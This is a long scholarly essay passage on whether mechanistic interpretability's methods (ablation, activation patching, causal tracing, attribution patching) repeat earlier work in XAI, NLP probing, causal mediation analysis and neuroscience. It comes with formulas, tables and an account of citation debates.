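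Elhage and colleagues said that they were following earlier papers on attention heads, and that the largest difference was "a matter of goals", because they wanted an end-to-end account of the mechanism rather than a description of attention patterns. They also acknowledged that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and cited a paper by Dong and colleagues that had derived the same breakdown of a model into paths.

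They also used induction heads to show when the existing criticism of attention maps as explanations applies. An induction head's attention is informative because it shows which token the model is about to repeat. The previous-token head's attention is misleading on its own, because its purpose only becomes clear from how the induction head uses its output.

So the charge of missing citations does not fit this paper well, even though it is the founding document of MI on language models. It does cover the probing literature only briefly, saying that it can't do justice to "Bertology" (the large body of research on BERT and similar models) and referring readers to a review.

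Voita and colleagues' work was causal, so defenders also can't say that linguists had only correlations. The 2021 paper differs from the 2019 work by trying to explain how several components work together. This is a real advance, but a narrower one than a new standard of evidence.

### Coordinated discovery

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook describe mainstream XAI as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many methods, identify the situations where people need explanations, and match methods to situations.

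Kästner and Crook think that separate explanations of a system's behavior are often useful. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations can show people what they would have had to change to get a different decision. But even many such explanations together don't explain how the system works as a whole. Kästner and Crook argue that people need that overall explanation to anticipate what a system will do in new situations, especially where safety is at stake.

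Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the model relies on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

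Kästner and Crook want XAI researchers to investigate networks as biologists investigate organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour down into smaller functions, locate each function in part of the network, and then rebuild the mechanism to see whether it works. They would need to coordinate their methods because each one picks up only one kind of information. An EEG, for example, records the brain's electrical activity but can't show its structure.

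They take the Circuits team's work on curve detectors as their model. The team first generated images that strongly excited the neurons, which suggested that the neurons detected curves, and then checked the neurons' responses to natural photographs. But the neurons might have been detecting a few particular curved objects, so the team also tested artificial curves and found that neither colour nor fill made a difference.

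Kästner and Crook also answer several objections:

- **Large models have too many parameters.** Researchers don't need to inspect every weight, because the same patterns recur and an abstract description is often enough.
- **Biologists don't understand the brain either.** With a network, researchers know every weight and can perform any intervention they like with complete precision.
- **The work is too slow to keep up with new models.** Findings about one model may carry over to others, and a demand for slow, careful study before deployment could be a good thing in high-stakes uses.

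The first and third replies depend on how much structure models share, which is an empirical question. The second is convincing about access but not about understanding. Elhage and colleagues knew every weight in their one-layer models and still ended up with tables too large for anyone to understand.

A bigger problem for the defence is that Kästner and Crook compare XAI methods used one at a time with MI methods used together. They call the two approaches complementary, allow that MI researchers can use XAI methods as tools, and recommend that XAI researchers take up MI. On their account, the two approaches differ in how people organise an investigation, so someone who combined old XAI methods in a sustained study of one network could be doing MI.

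Their contrast also leaves out NLP interpretability. Linguists had spent years probing BERT, mapping its attention and intervening on its parts, and the literature had grown large enough to be nicknamed BERTology. They may have coordinated less closely than a single team could, but they weren't matching off-the-shelf explanations to customers.

### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer the most explicit test. An explanation is mechanistic, they say, if it meets four conditions:

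- **Model-level.** It explains the neural network itself rather than the larger system around it, which may include prompts, tools and several models working together. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its written reasoning is system-level.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that are really in the network. A convenient fiction that helps people predict the model's behaviour doesn't qualify.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps. Correlations fail this condition, and so do explanations by purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood") and by general law.
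- **Falsifiable.** Some possible result would show that it is wrong.

They combine these conditions with a strict definition of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs.

In the cabinet example, one program might find the grammatical subject and check its number, while another checks the number of the first noun. Both give "are" for "The keys to the cabinet", and they might agree on thousands of similar phrases. A researcher who compared only their outputs could pick the wrong one.

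Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's test for when activations *represent* a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations, removing the information must damage the model's performance, and inserting it where it doesn't belong must make the model more likely to err in the expected way. A successful probe meets only the first requirement. In this respect, MI as they define it requires more evidence than an ordinary probing study provides.

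But linguists had also asked for stronger evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) and Elazar and colleagues (2021) that used interventions to check whether models relied on the information that probes had found. So the four criteria distinguish good causal work from merely correlational work, and each community has produced both.

The criteria are also hard to meet. The requirement that explanations have no gaps excludes most explanations of large models, including the usual account of induction heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions are necessary to what active MI researchers do, but this is hard to reconcile with the broad definition that Google DeepMind's team has since adopted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions work better as an ideal for the field than as a description of who belongs to it.

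They also admit that the best explanation depends partly on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do with it. Someone who needs a guarantee about a dangerous system requires more precision than someone who wants a rough way to monitor it. XAI researchers have long said much the same about their own explanations, which weakens the contrast between the two fields.

The project also relies on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, which in its weaker form holds that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They give no arguments for it and invite others to prove or refute it. If it is false, reverse engineering still has a different goal from scoring inputs, but nobody can reach that goal.

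### Does a distinct culture make a distinct field?

In 2022, Nanda wrote that MI "feels distinct". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he was referring to its epistemics, meaning how its researchers decide what to believe, as well as to its culture and research taste.

Culture, research taste and epistemics don't support the defence equally. A field can have a distinct culture and still run the same experiments as everyone else. Research taste is closer to the defenders' point, because people who care about algorithms will choose different problems from people who want to help a bank explain its decisions. Epistemics could support a difference in kind if MI researchers really did reject results that others would accept.

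Nanda described such an ambition in his 2024 talk, when he said that researchers should achieve a rigorous understanding "without tricking ourselves". But critics of probing had the same worry, and insiders' feeling that their standards are higher is weak evidence that they are. Nanda's remark is good evidence that the community saw itself as different in 2022, but little evidence that published MI papers live up to the ambition.

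### How much the difference in goals can excuse

A difference in goals doesn't answer the claim that the methods are old. A linguist and an MI researcher can ablate the same head in the same model, one to learn whether it matters for grammar and the other to find its place in a circuit. They need different follow-up experiments, but the ablation has the same pitfalls for both. If earlier researchers documented those pitfalls, the MI researcher has as much reason as anyone to read their work. A new goal can justify a new name for the project, but it doesn't justify renaming the method or failing to cite earlier work on it.

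The defence also applies only to work that pursues the goal, and much of what is now called MI does not. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse engineering as its guiding goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described turning instead to tasks that researchers can test on today's models. He had already told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a simple and boring technique that works.

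He may well be right about that. But if a team uses a probe to detect misbehaviour without asking how the model computes what the probe detects, it can't cite the goal of recovering algorithms to distinguish its work from earlier probing.

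## Two middle views: shared techniques with different objects, and rediscovery as normal science

Someone can agree that most MI methods are old and still think MI researchers did little wrong. They might argue that different fields use the same techniques to study different things, or that scientists rediscover ideas all the time and often benefit from it.

### One definition for three kinds of attribution

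Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these fields share techniques. They compare attribution methods from XAI and MI with those from data-centric AI, which studies the data that models learn from.

Suppose a model correctly predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". An XAI researcher might score each word for how much it contributed to the prediction. A data-centric researcher would score the sentences in the training data, and an MI researcher might score the model's attention heads. Zhang and colleagues treat all of this as one problem. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the researcher wants an attribution function $g$ that gives each item a score for its influence on the output $f(x)$:

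- $\phi_i(x)$ is the score of the input feature $x_i$, such as the word "keys".
- $\psi_j(x)$ is the score of the training example $x^{(j)}$, such as one sentence the model learned from.
- $\gamma_k(x)$ is the score of the component $c_k$, such as one attention head.

On this definition the problems differ only in which items $g$ scores.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that researchers calculate the scores with the same three techniques. *Perturbation* means changing or removing an item and seeing what happens to the output. For example, the researcher deletes the word "keys", retrains the model without a certain sentence, or ablates an attention head. *Gradient* methods use derivatives to estimate an item's influence, which usually takes much less computation. For a *linear approximation*, the researcher records the output with many combinations of items removed, then fits a simple model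 that predicts the output by adding up the scores of the items still present.

Their table sorts nearly 50 methods in this way. Here is one method for each combination they filled:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, direct | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Perturbation, Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
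| Perturbation, other game theory | Core value | Data Banzhaf | (none listed) |
| Perturbation, learned masks | L2X | (none listed) | Subnetwork pruning |
| Gradients, first derivatives | Vanilla gradients | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Gradients, second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | (none listed) |
| Gradients, summed along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
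| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Causal tracing is another name for activation patching, and attribution patching is a gradient estimate of its effect.

In all six rows of the table that have both an input method and a component method, the oldest input method came at least three years before the oldest component method, as a critic of MI would expect. For example, Zhang and colleagues date vanilla gradients to 2013 and attribution patching to 2023, and LIME to 2016 and COAR to 2024. Their lists are selective, and an earlier date doesn't prove borrowing. But it does mean that someone inventing a component method could usually have looked up how the same technique had worked on inputs.

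### Why the shared techniques matter

The best reason to look up the earlier work is that the techniques have the same weaknesses whether they score attention heads, input words or training sentences. Removing one item at a time can miss an attention head that has a backup, a word that marks the subject as plural when another word does too, or a training sentence that has a near-duplicate.

Shapley values, from game theory, are one remedy. The researcher measures how much the output changes when an item is added to a subset of the other items, and averages this over all possible subsets. With $n$ training examples there are $2^n$ subsets, and each requires training a new model, so in practice researchers approximate the values. They first applied the idea to inputs, then to training data and neurons. An MI researcher who worries about backup heads can therefore look to this earlier work for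 a remedy and an idea of how much computation it requires.

Zhang and colleagues find other ideas shared by research that scores inputs, data and components. Researchers in all three areas have averaged over random noise or repeated runs to get steadier results. They also check their scores in similar ways, for instance by removing the highest-scoring items and seeing whether the model gets worse. All three areas have the same unsolved problem that a method can do well on one such check and badly on another.

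It is less clear how deep the similarity goes. The strongest mathematical result covers only the input column. In 2022, Tessa Han, one of the four, and other colleagues showed that eight well-known input methods, including LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, all fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near a given input. The methods differ only in what counts as "near" and how they measure error. These differences are part of the reason two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

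Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that something similar holds for the other columns. Component methods, for example, might all approximate the model's predictions as a function of its components. This has not been proved, so the three columns do not yet have a common theory, although they share techniques.

### The empty cells

Zhang and colleagues see the empty cells in their table as research opportunities, and they highlight two in the component column. Many ideas from game theory other than the Shapley value have never been tried on components. Second derivatives haven't been tried on components either, but other researchers use them to study how input features interact and to estimate the influence of training data.

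A cell may also be empty because the method would be impractical or useless. Learning a mask over training examples, for instance, could require retraining the model for each mask. Computational demands explain the missing second derivatives less well, since Grosse and colleagues had applied a method of that type to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by 2023. An empty cell shows only that nobody on their list has tried the method. If somebody fills one of these cells and gets better explanations than existing component methods give, that would be good evidence that the separation had held MI back.

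They also want researchers to combine methods from different columns. Input scores may suggest that a model isn't relying on a sensitive feature, such as a person's sex, while component scores reveal neurons that encode a biased pattern. This is a practical reason to keep both kinds of method, regardless of who invented them.

### Objections to the unified view

Zhang and colleagues answer several objections, including that the fields have done well by developing separately and should continue to do so. The argument is that each field has its own motivations and best practices, and similar methods to compare against. People who score training data can compare their results with other ways of choosing a small training set, and people who score components can compare theirs with methods for pruning networks. Zhang and colleagues accept that comparisons are easier within a field, but reply that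 recognizing the connections between fields doesn't prevent such comparisons and can suggest new research.

Another objection is that XAI researchers often sort methods differently already, by whether they work on any model or need access to a particular model's internals. Zhang and colleagues answer that this distinction doesn't help compare all three columns, because every component method needs access to the internals.

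They also consider whether Saphra and Wiegreffe's history counts against their view, since it shows that communities attach different meanings to their terms. They conclude that it supports their view, because communities can use much the same methods even when they mean different things by a word. That seems right, but they also rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for the claim that terminology is fragmented, so their own paper is not independent evidence for it.

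The strongest objection is that some methods don't fit the scheme. Zhang and colleagues concede this and give the SAE as their example from MI. Training an SAE is a different kind of work from scoring attention heads, because the researcher doesn't start with a list of components to score. The researcher is trying to find out what should be on that list, since the directions in the SAE's dictionary don't exist as separate parts of the network. Once the SAE is trained, the researcher can score those directions with perturbation or gradients.

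Zhang and colleagues say that their categories still cover most representative methods. This is fair for attribution. But they describe component attribution as only one branch of MI, and SAEs were central to the field when they wrote. Their table also has no place for ordinary probes or for the weight analysis that revealed induction heads. So they have a strong case that MI's ablation, patching and gradient methods are related to older XAI methods, but a much weaker one that the two fields differ only in what they score.

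### Replies to Casper

In the comments on *EIS V*, Casper's 2023 post, the reader who had pointed him to Olah's and Nanda's writing about reverse engineering argued that rediscovery is normal. The reader didn't think it was necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names, and added that it was almost a running joke in academia that somebody always grumbles about a missing citation, often to their own work.

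Casper answered that it wasn't necessarily good either, and that the different terms had confused and limited him. He thought researchers who studied "entanglement" (roughly, superposition) had produced several valuable methods for building networks that are easier to interpret, while the safety community had produced none. He was less concerned about the missing citations in the early papers from Olah's team than about the confusion and redundant work caused by the line of research those papers had started.

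The reader then drew a distinction that Casper's post had lacked. The reader considered it completely normal for several groups in a research community to study the same topic with different words and ways of thinking. The reader agreed that it would be bad if a group had its own vocabulary merely because it didn't talk to anyone else, and people got confused or wasted resources as a result. But the reader thought many of Casper's points would be just as true of a normal field with several vocabularies.

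The reader wanted Casper to prove the worse case by naming a researcher who had claimed that something was new, along with the older paper that already contained it, or by giving a real example of avoidable confusion. The reader didn't think general remarks about who had engaged with which literature were enough, because nobody can read everything and outsiders can't see the conversations in which researchers share ideas. The reader also thought that people often publish on the same topic but much more rarely do exactly the same technical work.

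### Did Casper have an example?

Casper's post contains a few candidates. He named a 2021 paper by Hoyt and colleagues as an earlier case of probing without labelled examples, an approach described as unsupervised in the 2022 paper on contrast-consistent search. But he called his objections to the 2022 paper's terminology "nitpicks" and thought its approach was promising.

Casper was harsher about a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They trained a network with a new activation function that made neurons in the same layer compete, hoping that each neuron would respond to fewer unrelated things. Casper wrote that competition between neurons was an old way to reduce this entanglement, that even the 2012 image classifier AlexNet had used a version of it, and that the paper gave the impression of being more novel than it was. This is a good argument for a longer discussion of related work,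 but it doesn't show that the paper repeated an earlier experiment, because the older network only shared a similar mechanism.

But the reader's demand is also too strict, because an MI researcher can waste months without exactly repeating anyone's experiment, for instance by missing a better baseline or a known flaw in a method. Belinkov's complaint about representation engineering was partly about this kind of oversight.

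The history of "superposition" is the most useful case for this distinction. According to Casper, Bengio and colleagues described entanglement in neural networks in 2012. Olah and colleagues mentioned entanglement in their 2020 essay, but Casper says they gave no citation. In 2016, Arora and colleagues wrote about "polysemous" words, which have several meanings, and described their vectors as being in "superposition". So the MI community's terms already had a history in work on language.

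Yet Casper also thought that Olah's team knew the entanglement literature, and he found the discussion of it in their later work much more thorough. If so, the people who chose the new words were not isolated. Any isolation came later, when newcomers learned the new words and had no reason to search for the old one. Casper suspected something like this and wrote of "generational isolation". The gaps that Saphra and Wiegreffe found in popular MI guides make his suspicion more plausible.

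### The defence of reframing

The same reader went further and said that reinventing, renaming and even starting from scratch are valuable parts of scholarship that help a field progress. Another commenter strongly downvoted the post, mainly for this reason, and accused Casper of attacking a straw man. Casper replied that he didn't know of a strong argument for isolation, renaming or reinvention, and asked for one.

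The commenter linked to a general defence of reframing, which didn't persuade him. He wanted to know what anyone had gained in the cases he had described. In his view, the new vocabulary had made the safety community more insular.

It was a fair question, and the commenters didn't really answer it. Superposition may be their best example. Casper accepted that most papers on entanglement study autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their own input), whereas Olah's team was studying an image classifier, but he doubted that the difference mattered. However, someone who asks how an existing network represents more features than it has neurons has a different problem from someone trying to train a less entangled network, and may well look for a different solution. MI researchers did, and they settled on sparse dictionaries, though that doesn't mean the method succeeded.

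A third commenter, who was discussing causality research, made the best short argument for Casper's side: "It's hard to improve on a field you aren't familiar with." If hundreds of people are working on the same question, a newcomer who hasn't read their work is unlikely to have a new idea. The commenter was talking about finite factored sets, a theory from the safety community, and accepted that it differed from the standard academic approach. So someone can think a theory is original and still reasonably want its inventors to read more of the existing research.

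### Sharkey's family tree

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey sees rediscovery as part of a longer history. He uses the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, which is a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. "Normal science" is the work of solving puzzles within a paradigm. Sharkey says MI took almost all its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism.

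His examples go well beyond ablation and the experiments of Hubel and Wiesel:

- **Concepts.** Connectionists already thought that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. For the last idea he cites Paul Smolensky's work from 1990.
- **Methods.** Neuroscientists used sparse coding, the basis of SAEs, and other ways of simplifying large recordings of activity. He cites a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field on sparse coding.
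- **Standards.** In 2005, neuroscientists could publish the discovery of a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the human brain. In 2021, MI researchers could publish the discovery of a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

On this account, Olah and colleagues were doing normal science in 2020 when they wrote that networks consist of features joined into circuits, because they were applying old ideas to a new kind of network. Sharkey doesn't think they meant these claims to be novel.

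Sharkey agrees with the critics that the ideas are old, but he traces them to different sources. Casper pointed to program synthesis and entanglement, the NLP researchers to their own conferences, and one of Sharkey's commenters to XAI. The origins of MI and XAI overlap more than this disagreement suggests. Sharkey counts Zeiler and Fergus's work on image classifiers, and a 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, as early mechanistic interpretability. In their table, Zhang and colleagues credit the same researchers with occlusion and vanilla gradients, two founding methods of input attribution. Both fields can therefore claim these papers, and it is hard to argue that either took them from the other.

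Sharkey warned readers that his post was "vague and handwavy", and said it was reasonable to see MI as a branch of machine learning instead. A commenter with a background in neuroscience thought the parallels were often too general. They said it was a stretch to credit most of the concepts to neuroscience, because they date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were much less separate. (This objection is weaker against the connectionist half of Sharkey's claim.) The commenter also said that scientists in practically every field turn something up or down and see what happens, and was sure that MI researchers would have thought of ablation even if computational neuroscience had never existed.

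The commenter found some of the narrower parallels more convincing, such as the use of dimensionality reduction to look for cycles in a network's activity. Giving more weight to narrow parallels is a sensible rule for the whole dispute. "Change a part and watch the output" is too general to show that one field copied another, and so are the perturbation rows in Zhang and colleagues' table. A specific method like sparse coding is much better evidence, because two groups are less likely to arrive at it independently.

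### How much time would reading have saved?

Adam Shai, another commenter, asked Sharkey what difference any of this should make to researchers. Sharkey said that in the past he might have told them to learn more computational neuroscience and connectionism, since this might have saved the MI community some time, though he didn't think "a huge amount". He also thought MI had since largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of interesting ideas.

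The saving looks larger in his own history of the problem. He writes that Olah drew attention in 2018 to the trouble caused by neurons with several unrelated meanings, and that several years passed without much noticeable progress. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues' study of superposition set off a search for a solution, and MI researchers soon adopted sparse dictionary learning. By then the problem had been open for about four years, although a candidate solution had existed since 1996.

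Still, someone who knew about sparse coding in 2018 couldn't have known that it would work on a large language model. Sharkey was surprised by how few neuroscientists, who did know about sparse coding, had started studying such models. He credits the early MI researchers with seeing a field where few others did. He also thinks that by 2025 sparse dictionaries had run into a crisis of their own, including features that split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. If MI researchers had read more widely, they might only have reached that crisis sooner.

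## Comparing the methods: ablation, patching and gradient attribution

Arguments about whether researchers should have read earlier work are easier to settle one method at a time. Comparing two methods means writing both as formulas, looking for differences, and checking whether the later researchers cited the earlier ones.

Let $x$ be the clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and $x'$ the corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet". The metric $m$ is a number computed from the model's output, here its score for "are" minus its score for "is". A component's activation is $h(x)$ on the clean prompt and $h(x')$ on the corrupted one. The expression $m(x';\, h \leftarrow h(x))$ is the metric when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with that one component's activation replaced by $h(x)$.

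### Occlusion and ablation

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognises an object or just relies on the scene around it. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct label fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but left a ball visible, the predicted label became "tennis ball".

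The occlusion score for a region $i$ is a subtraction:

$$m(x) - m(x \text{ with region } i \text{ greyed out})$$

Zero ablation is the same subtraction carried out inside the network:

$$m(x) - m(x;\, h \leftarrow 0)$$

Zeiler and Fergus were already examining the network's internals too. While they moved the square, they recorded the activity of a feature map, a group of neurons that all respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responded to writing on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. They also ran an ablation study on whole layers.

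Occlusion and ablation share the weakness that they can present a network with something unfamiliar, such as a grey square in a photograph. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant by Zhou and colleagues that used a patch of random pixels instead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) warns that altering pixels may lower a score simply because the network never saw such images in training. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives much the same warning about ablating components. If performance falls after an ablation, the researcher may have isolated the right circuit, or may just have broken the model with an unfamiliar change.

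Activation patching is one way around the problem. It replaces the component's activation with one that the network actually produces on another input. The idea came from statistics.

### Mediation analysis and activation patching

Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease the drug is supposed to treat. Part of the drug's effect then runs through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001 developed causal mediation analysis, which separates this indirect effect from the drug's direct effect.

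*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between input and output. In its example, a model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigns "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1.

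To find out how much of this rise runs through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has when the model reads "man". With "nurse" as $x'$, "man" as $x$ and the ratio as $m$, the indirect effect is:

$$\frac{m(x';\, h \leftarrow h(x))}{m(x')} - 1$$

The usual score for activation patching is:

$$m(x';\, h \leftarrow h(x)) - m(x')$$

Activation patching and causal mediation analysis use the same intervention. Vig and colleagues divided the change in their probability ratio by its starting value because the ratio varied a lot between prompts. They also tried plain differences between probabilities, and their findings held up. MI researchers don't dispute the equivalence. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that Nanda co-wrote, describes activation patching as "also known as causal mediation analysis".

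One smaller difference is that Vig and colleagues replaced a head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws from each token, while later researchers often replace the head's output. Vig and colleagues also did some things that critics still had to ask of MI researchers years later, such as repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. In the trained GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, but the random network showed no similar pattern.

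The 2020 paper described mediation analysis as unexplored in interpreting deep language models, and cited both the statisticians and earlier linguists who had intervened on activations. So it too brought an old method into a new field, with full credit.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used activation swapping for a more ambitious purpose. They studied models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Anything that dances also moves, so "dance" entails "move". Adding "not" reverses the relation, so "not move" entails "not dance".

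A short algorithm solves the task by storing the relation between the two words in a variable, checking for "not", and reversing the relation if it finds one. A BERT model trained on ordinary examples had not learned this algorithm. It scored 94.4% on sentences without negation but 2.2% on sentences with it. After further training on negated sentences, it scored 90% on negated sentences with new word pairs.

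That score still didn't prove that BERT was following the algorithm. So the researchers looked for a place in BERT that stored the variable, using what they called interchange interventions. They took an internal vector from one example and inserted it into another:

$$m(x';\, h \leftarrow h(x))$$

They then compared BERT's answer with the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap in its variable's value. The two agreed on large subsets of the data, and the researchers concluded that BERT at least partially implemented the algorithm.

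Geiger and colleagues cited the gender-bias study and added a precise prediction for each swap, where Vig and colleagues had measured only the size of an effect. This is awkward for anyone who defends MI by pointing to its goal of recovering algorithms, because Geiger and colleagues were explicitly testing for an algorithm within weeks of Olah's first Circuits article. However, they started with the algorithm and looked for it in the network, whereas the Circuits team hoped to read unknown algorithms off the weights.

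### Causal tracing and the credit to ROME

The ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), used a version called causal tracing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) breaks it into three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a factual prompt and predicts the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the words that name the subject, which lowers the probability of that answer.
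3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher restores one internal vector to its clean value and sees how much of the probability comes back.

Kevin Meng and his ROME co-authors did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of the word vectors, and they repeated the procedure ten times for each prompt. Before they added noise, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. When they restored the most influential vector at the last token of the subject's name, the average was 19.5%.

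The formula is the same as for activation patching, but with a noisy copy of $x$ in place of $x'$. With noise, the researcher doesn't have to write a matching prompt, but the method is cruder because it damages all of the model's information about the subject.

Causal tracing also kept the vocabulary of mediation analysis, with the average total effect and the average indirect effect as its main measurements. The gender-bias paper and the ROME paper also share an author, Yonatan Belinkov, the critic of representation engineering.

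In his 2022 guide, Nanda nevertheless credited activation patching to the ROME paper. But in his post on attribution patching, which refers readers to the guide, he named the gender-bias study as the earliest work of this kind he had seen, and said that Pearl's work heavily inspired it. He explained that he first came across the technique in the ROME paper, and that he wasn't sure where the names "activation patching" and "causal tracing" came from.

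In the guide, Nanda therefore seems to be crediting the source he learned the technique from. He got the history right when he wrote about it at greater length.

MI researchers did make their own contribution by distinguishing between the two directions of the swap. Nanda explains that patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary*.

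Suppose two heads each carry the subject's number and the model needs only one of them. Patching either clean activation into the corrupted run restores "are", but corrupting either one in the clean run does nothing because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, the results reverse. A researcher who patches in only one direction can easily miss part of a circuit.

### The same gradient formula, three times

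Activation patching scales poorly because each component requires a separate run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

A gradient measures how steeply $m$ rises or falls as $h$ changes. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the change in $h$ gives an estimate of the effect on $m$. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every component. Nanda estimates that this makes the GPT-2 XL calculation about 30,000 times faster.

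Several groups had already used the same idea for other purposes:

| Method | What it scores | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Input features | $x_i \, \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$ |
| Taylor score | Components that a researcher might prune | $\left\lvert h \cdot \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial h} \right\rvert$ |
| Integrated gradients | Input features | $(x_i - x'_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$ |
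| Attribution patching | Components | $\big(h(x) - h(x')\big) \cdot \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial h}$, with the gradient from the corrupted run |

Gradient times input is the oldest of these methods. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it to multiplying each coefficient in a linear model by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction.

The Taylor score comes from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller and faster by deleting the parts that matter least. Molchanov and colleagues used it on image networks in 2017. Michel, Levy and Neubig used a similar score on attention heads in their 2019 paper "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" In their work, $m$ is the model's training loss. They took the absolute value because the choice of what to delete depends on the size of the effect, not its direction.

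Apart from the absolute value, the Taylor score is gradient times input with an activation in place of a pixel. Attribution patching reduces to the same score if the replacement activation is zero. Nanda describes this special case in his post, where he multiplies a head's attention weights by their gradient and explains that this is a linear approximation to zero ablation.

His post credits much of the project to the interpretability team at Anthropic, where he did the work in early 2022, and thanks Olah for suggesting gradient-based approximations.

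Nanda acknowledged that there was a lot of earlier work on gradients. His favourite was integrated gradients, which he noted transfers easily from inputs to a model's internals. He also cited an earlier article that applied attribution to hidden activations, but said he had not come across anything that used gradients specifically to approximate patching between two similar prompts.

He did not mention pruning. Kramár and colleagues did in 2024, citing Molchanov, Michel and a still earlier 2016 paper by Figurnov and colleagues. So the MI literature did acknowledge this earlier work, but only after the method had a new name.

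### When a gradient gives the wrong answer

A slope describes what happens near one point, and a patch may move the activation a long way from there. Take a component with a single number as its activation, and suppose the metric depends on it like this:

$$m(h) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - h)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The metric therefore equals $h$ until $h$ reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Let the corrupted activation be 0 and the clean one 2.

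| | Clean into corrupted ($0 \to 2$) | Corrupted into clean ($2 \to 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| True change, from activation patching | +1 | −1 |
| Estimate from one gradient | +2 | 0 |
| Estimate from gradients averaged along the path | +1 | −1 |

The slope is 1 at the corrupted activation, and the activation moves by 2, so the estimate is 2. The slope is 0 at the clean activation, so the estimate is 0 and the component seems not to matter. Between the two activations, the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so the average slope is ½, which gives the right answer in both directions.

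This example is older than attribution patching. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function in 2017, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, to show that a gradient can score a feature at zero even when the feature matters. They credited Shrikumar and colleagues with reporting this problem, known as saturation, a year earlier. Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. They pointed out that economists had used the same calculation since 1974 to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

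Nanda described saturation in his post. If an activation starts on a flat stretch, the gradient misses its importance, and if it ends on one, the gradient exaggerates it. He worried less about exaggeration, since a researcher can patch the highest-scoring components afterwards and discard the false positives. But he did not say that integrated gradients was designed to address this problem.

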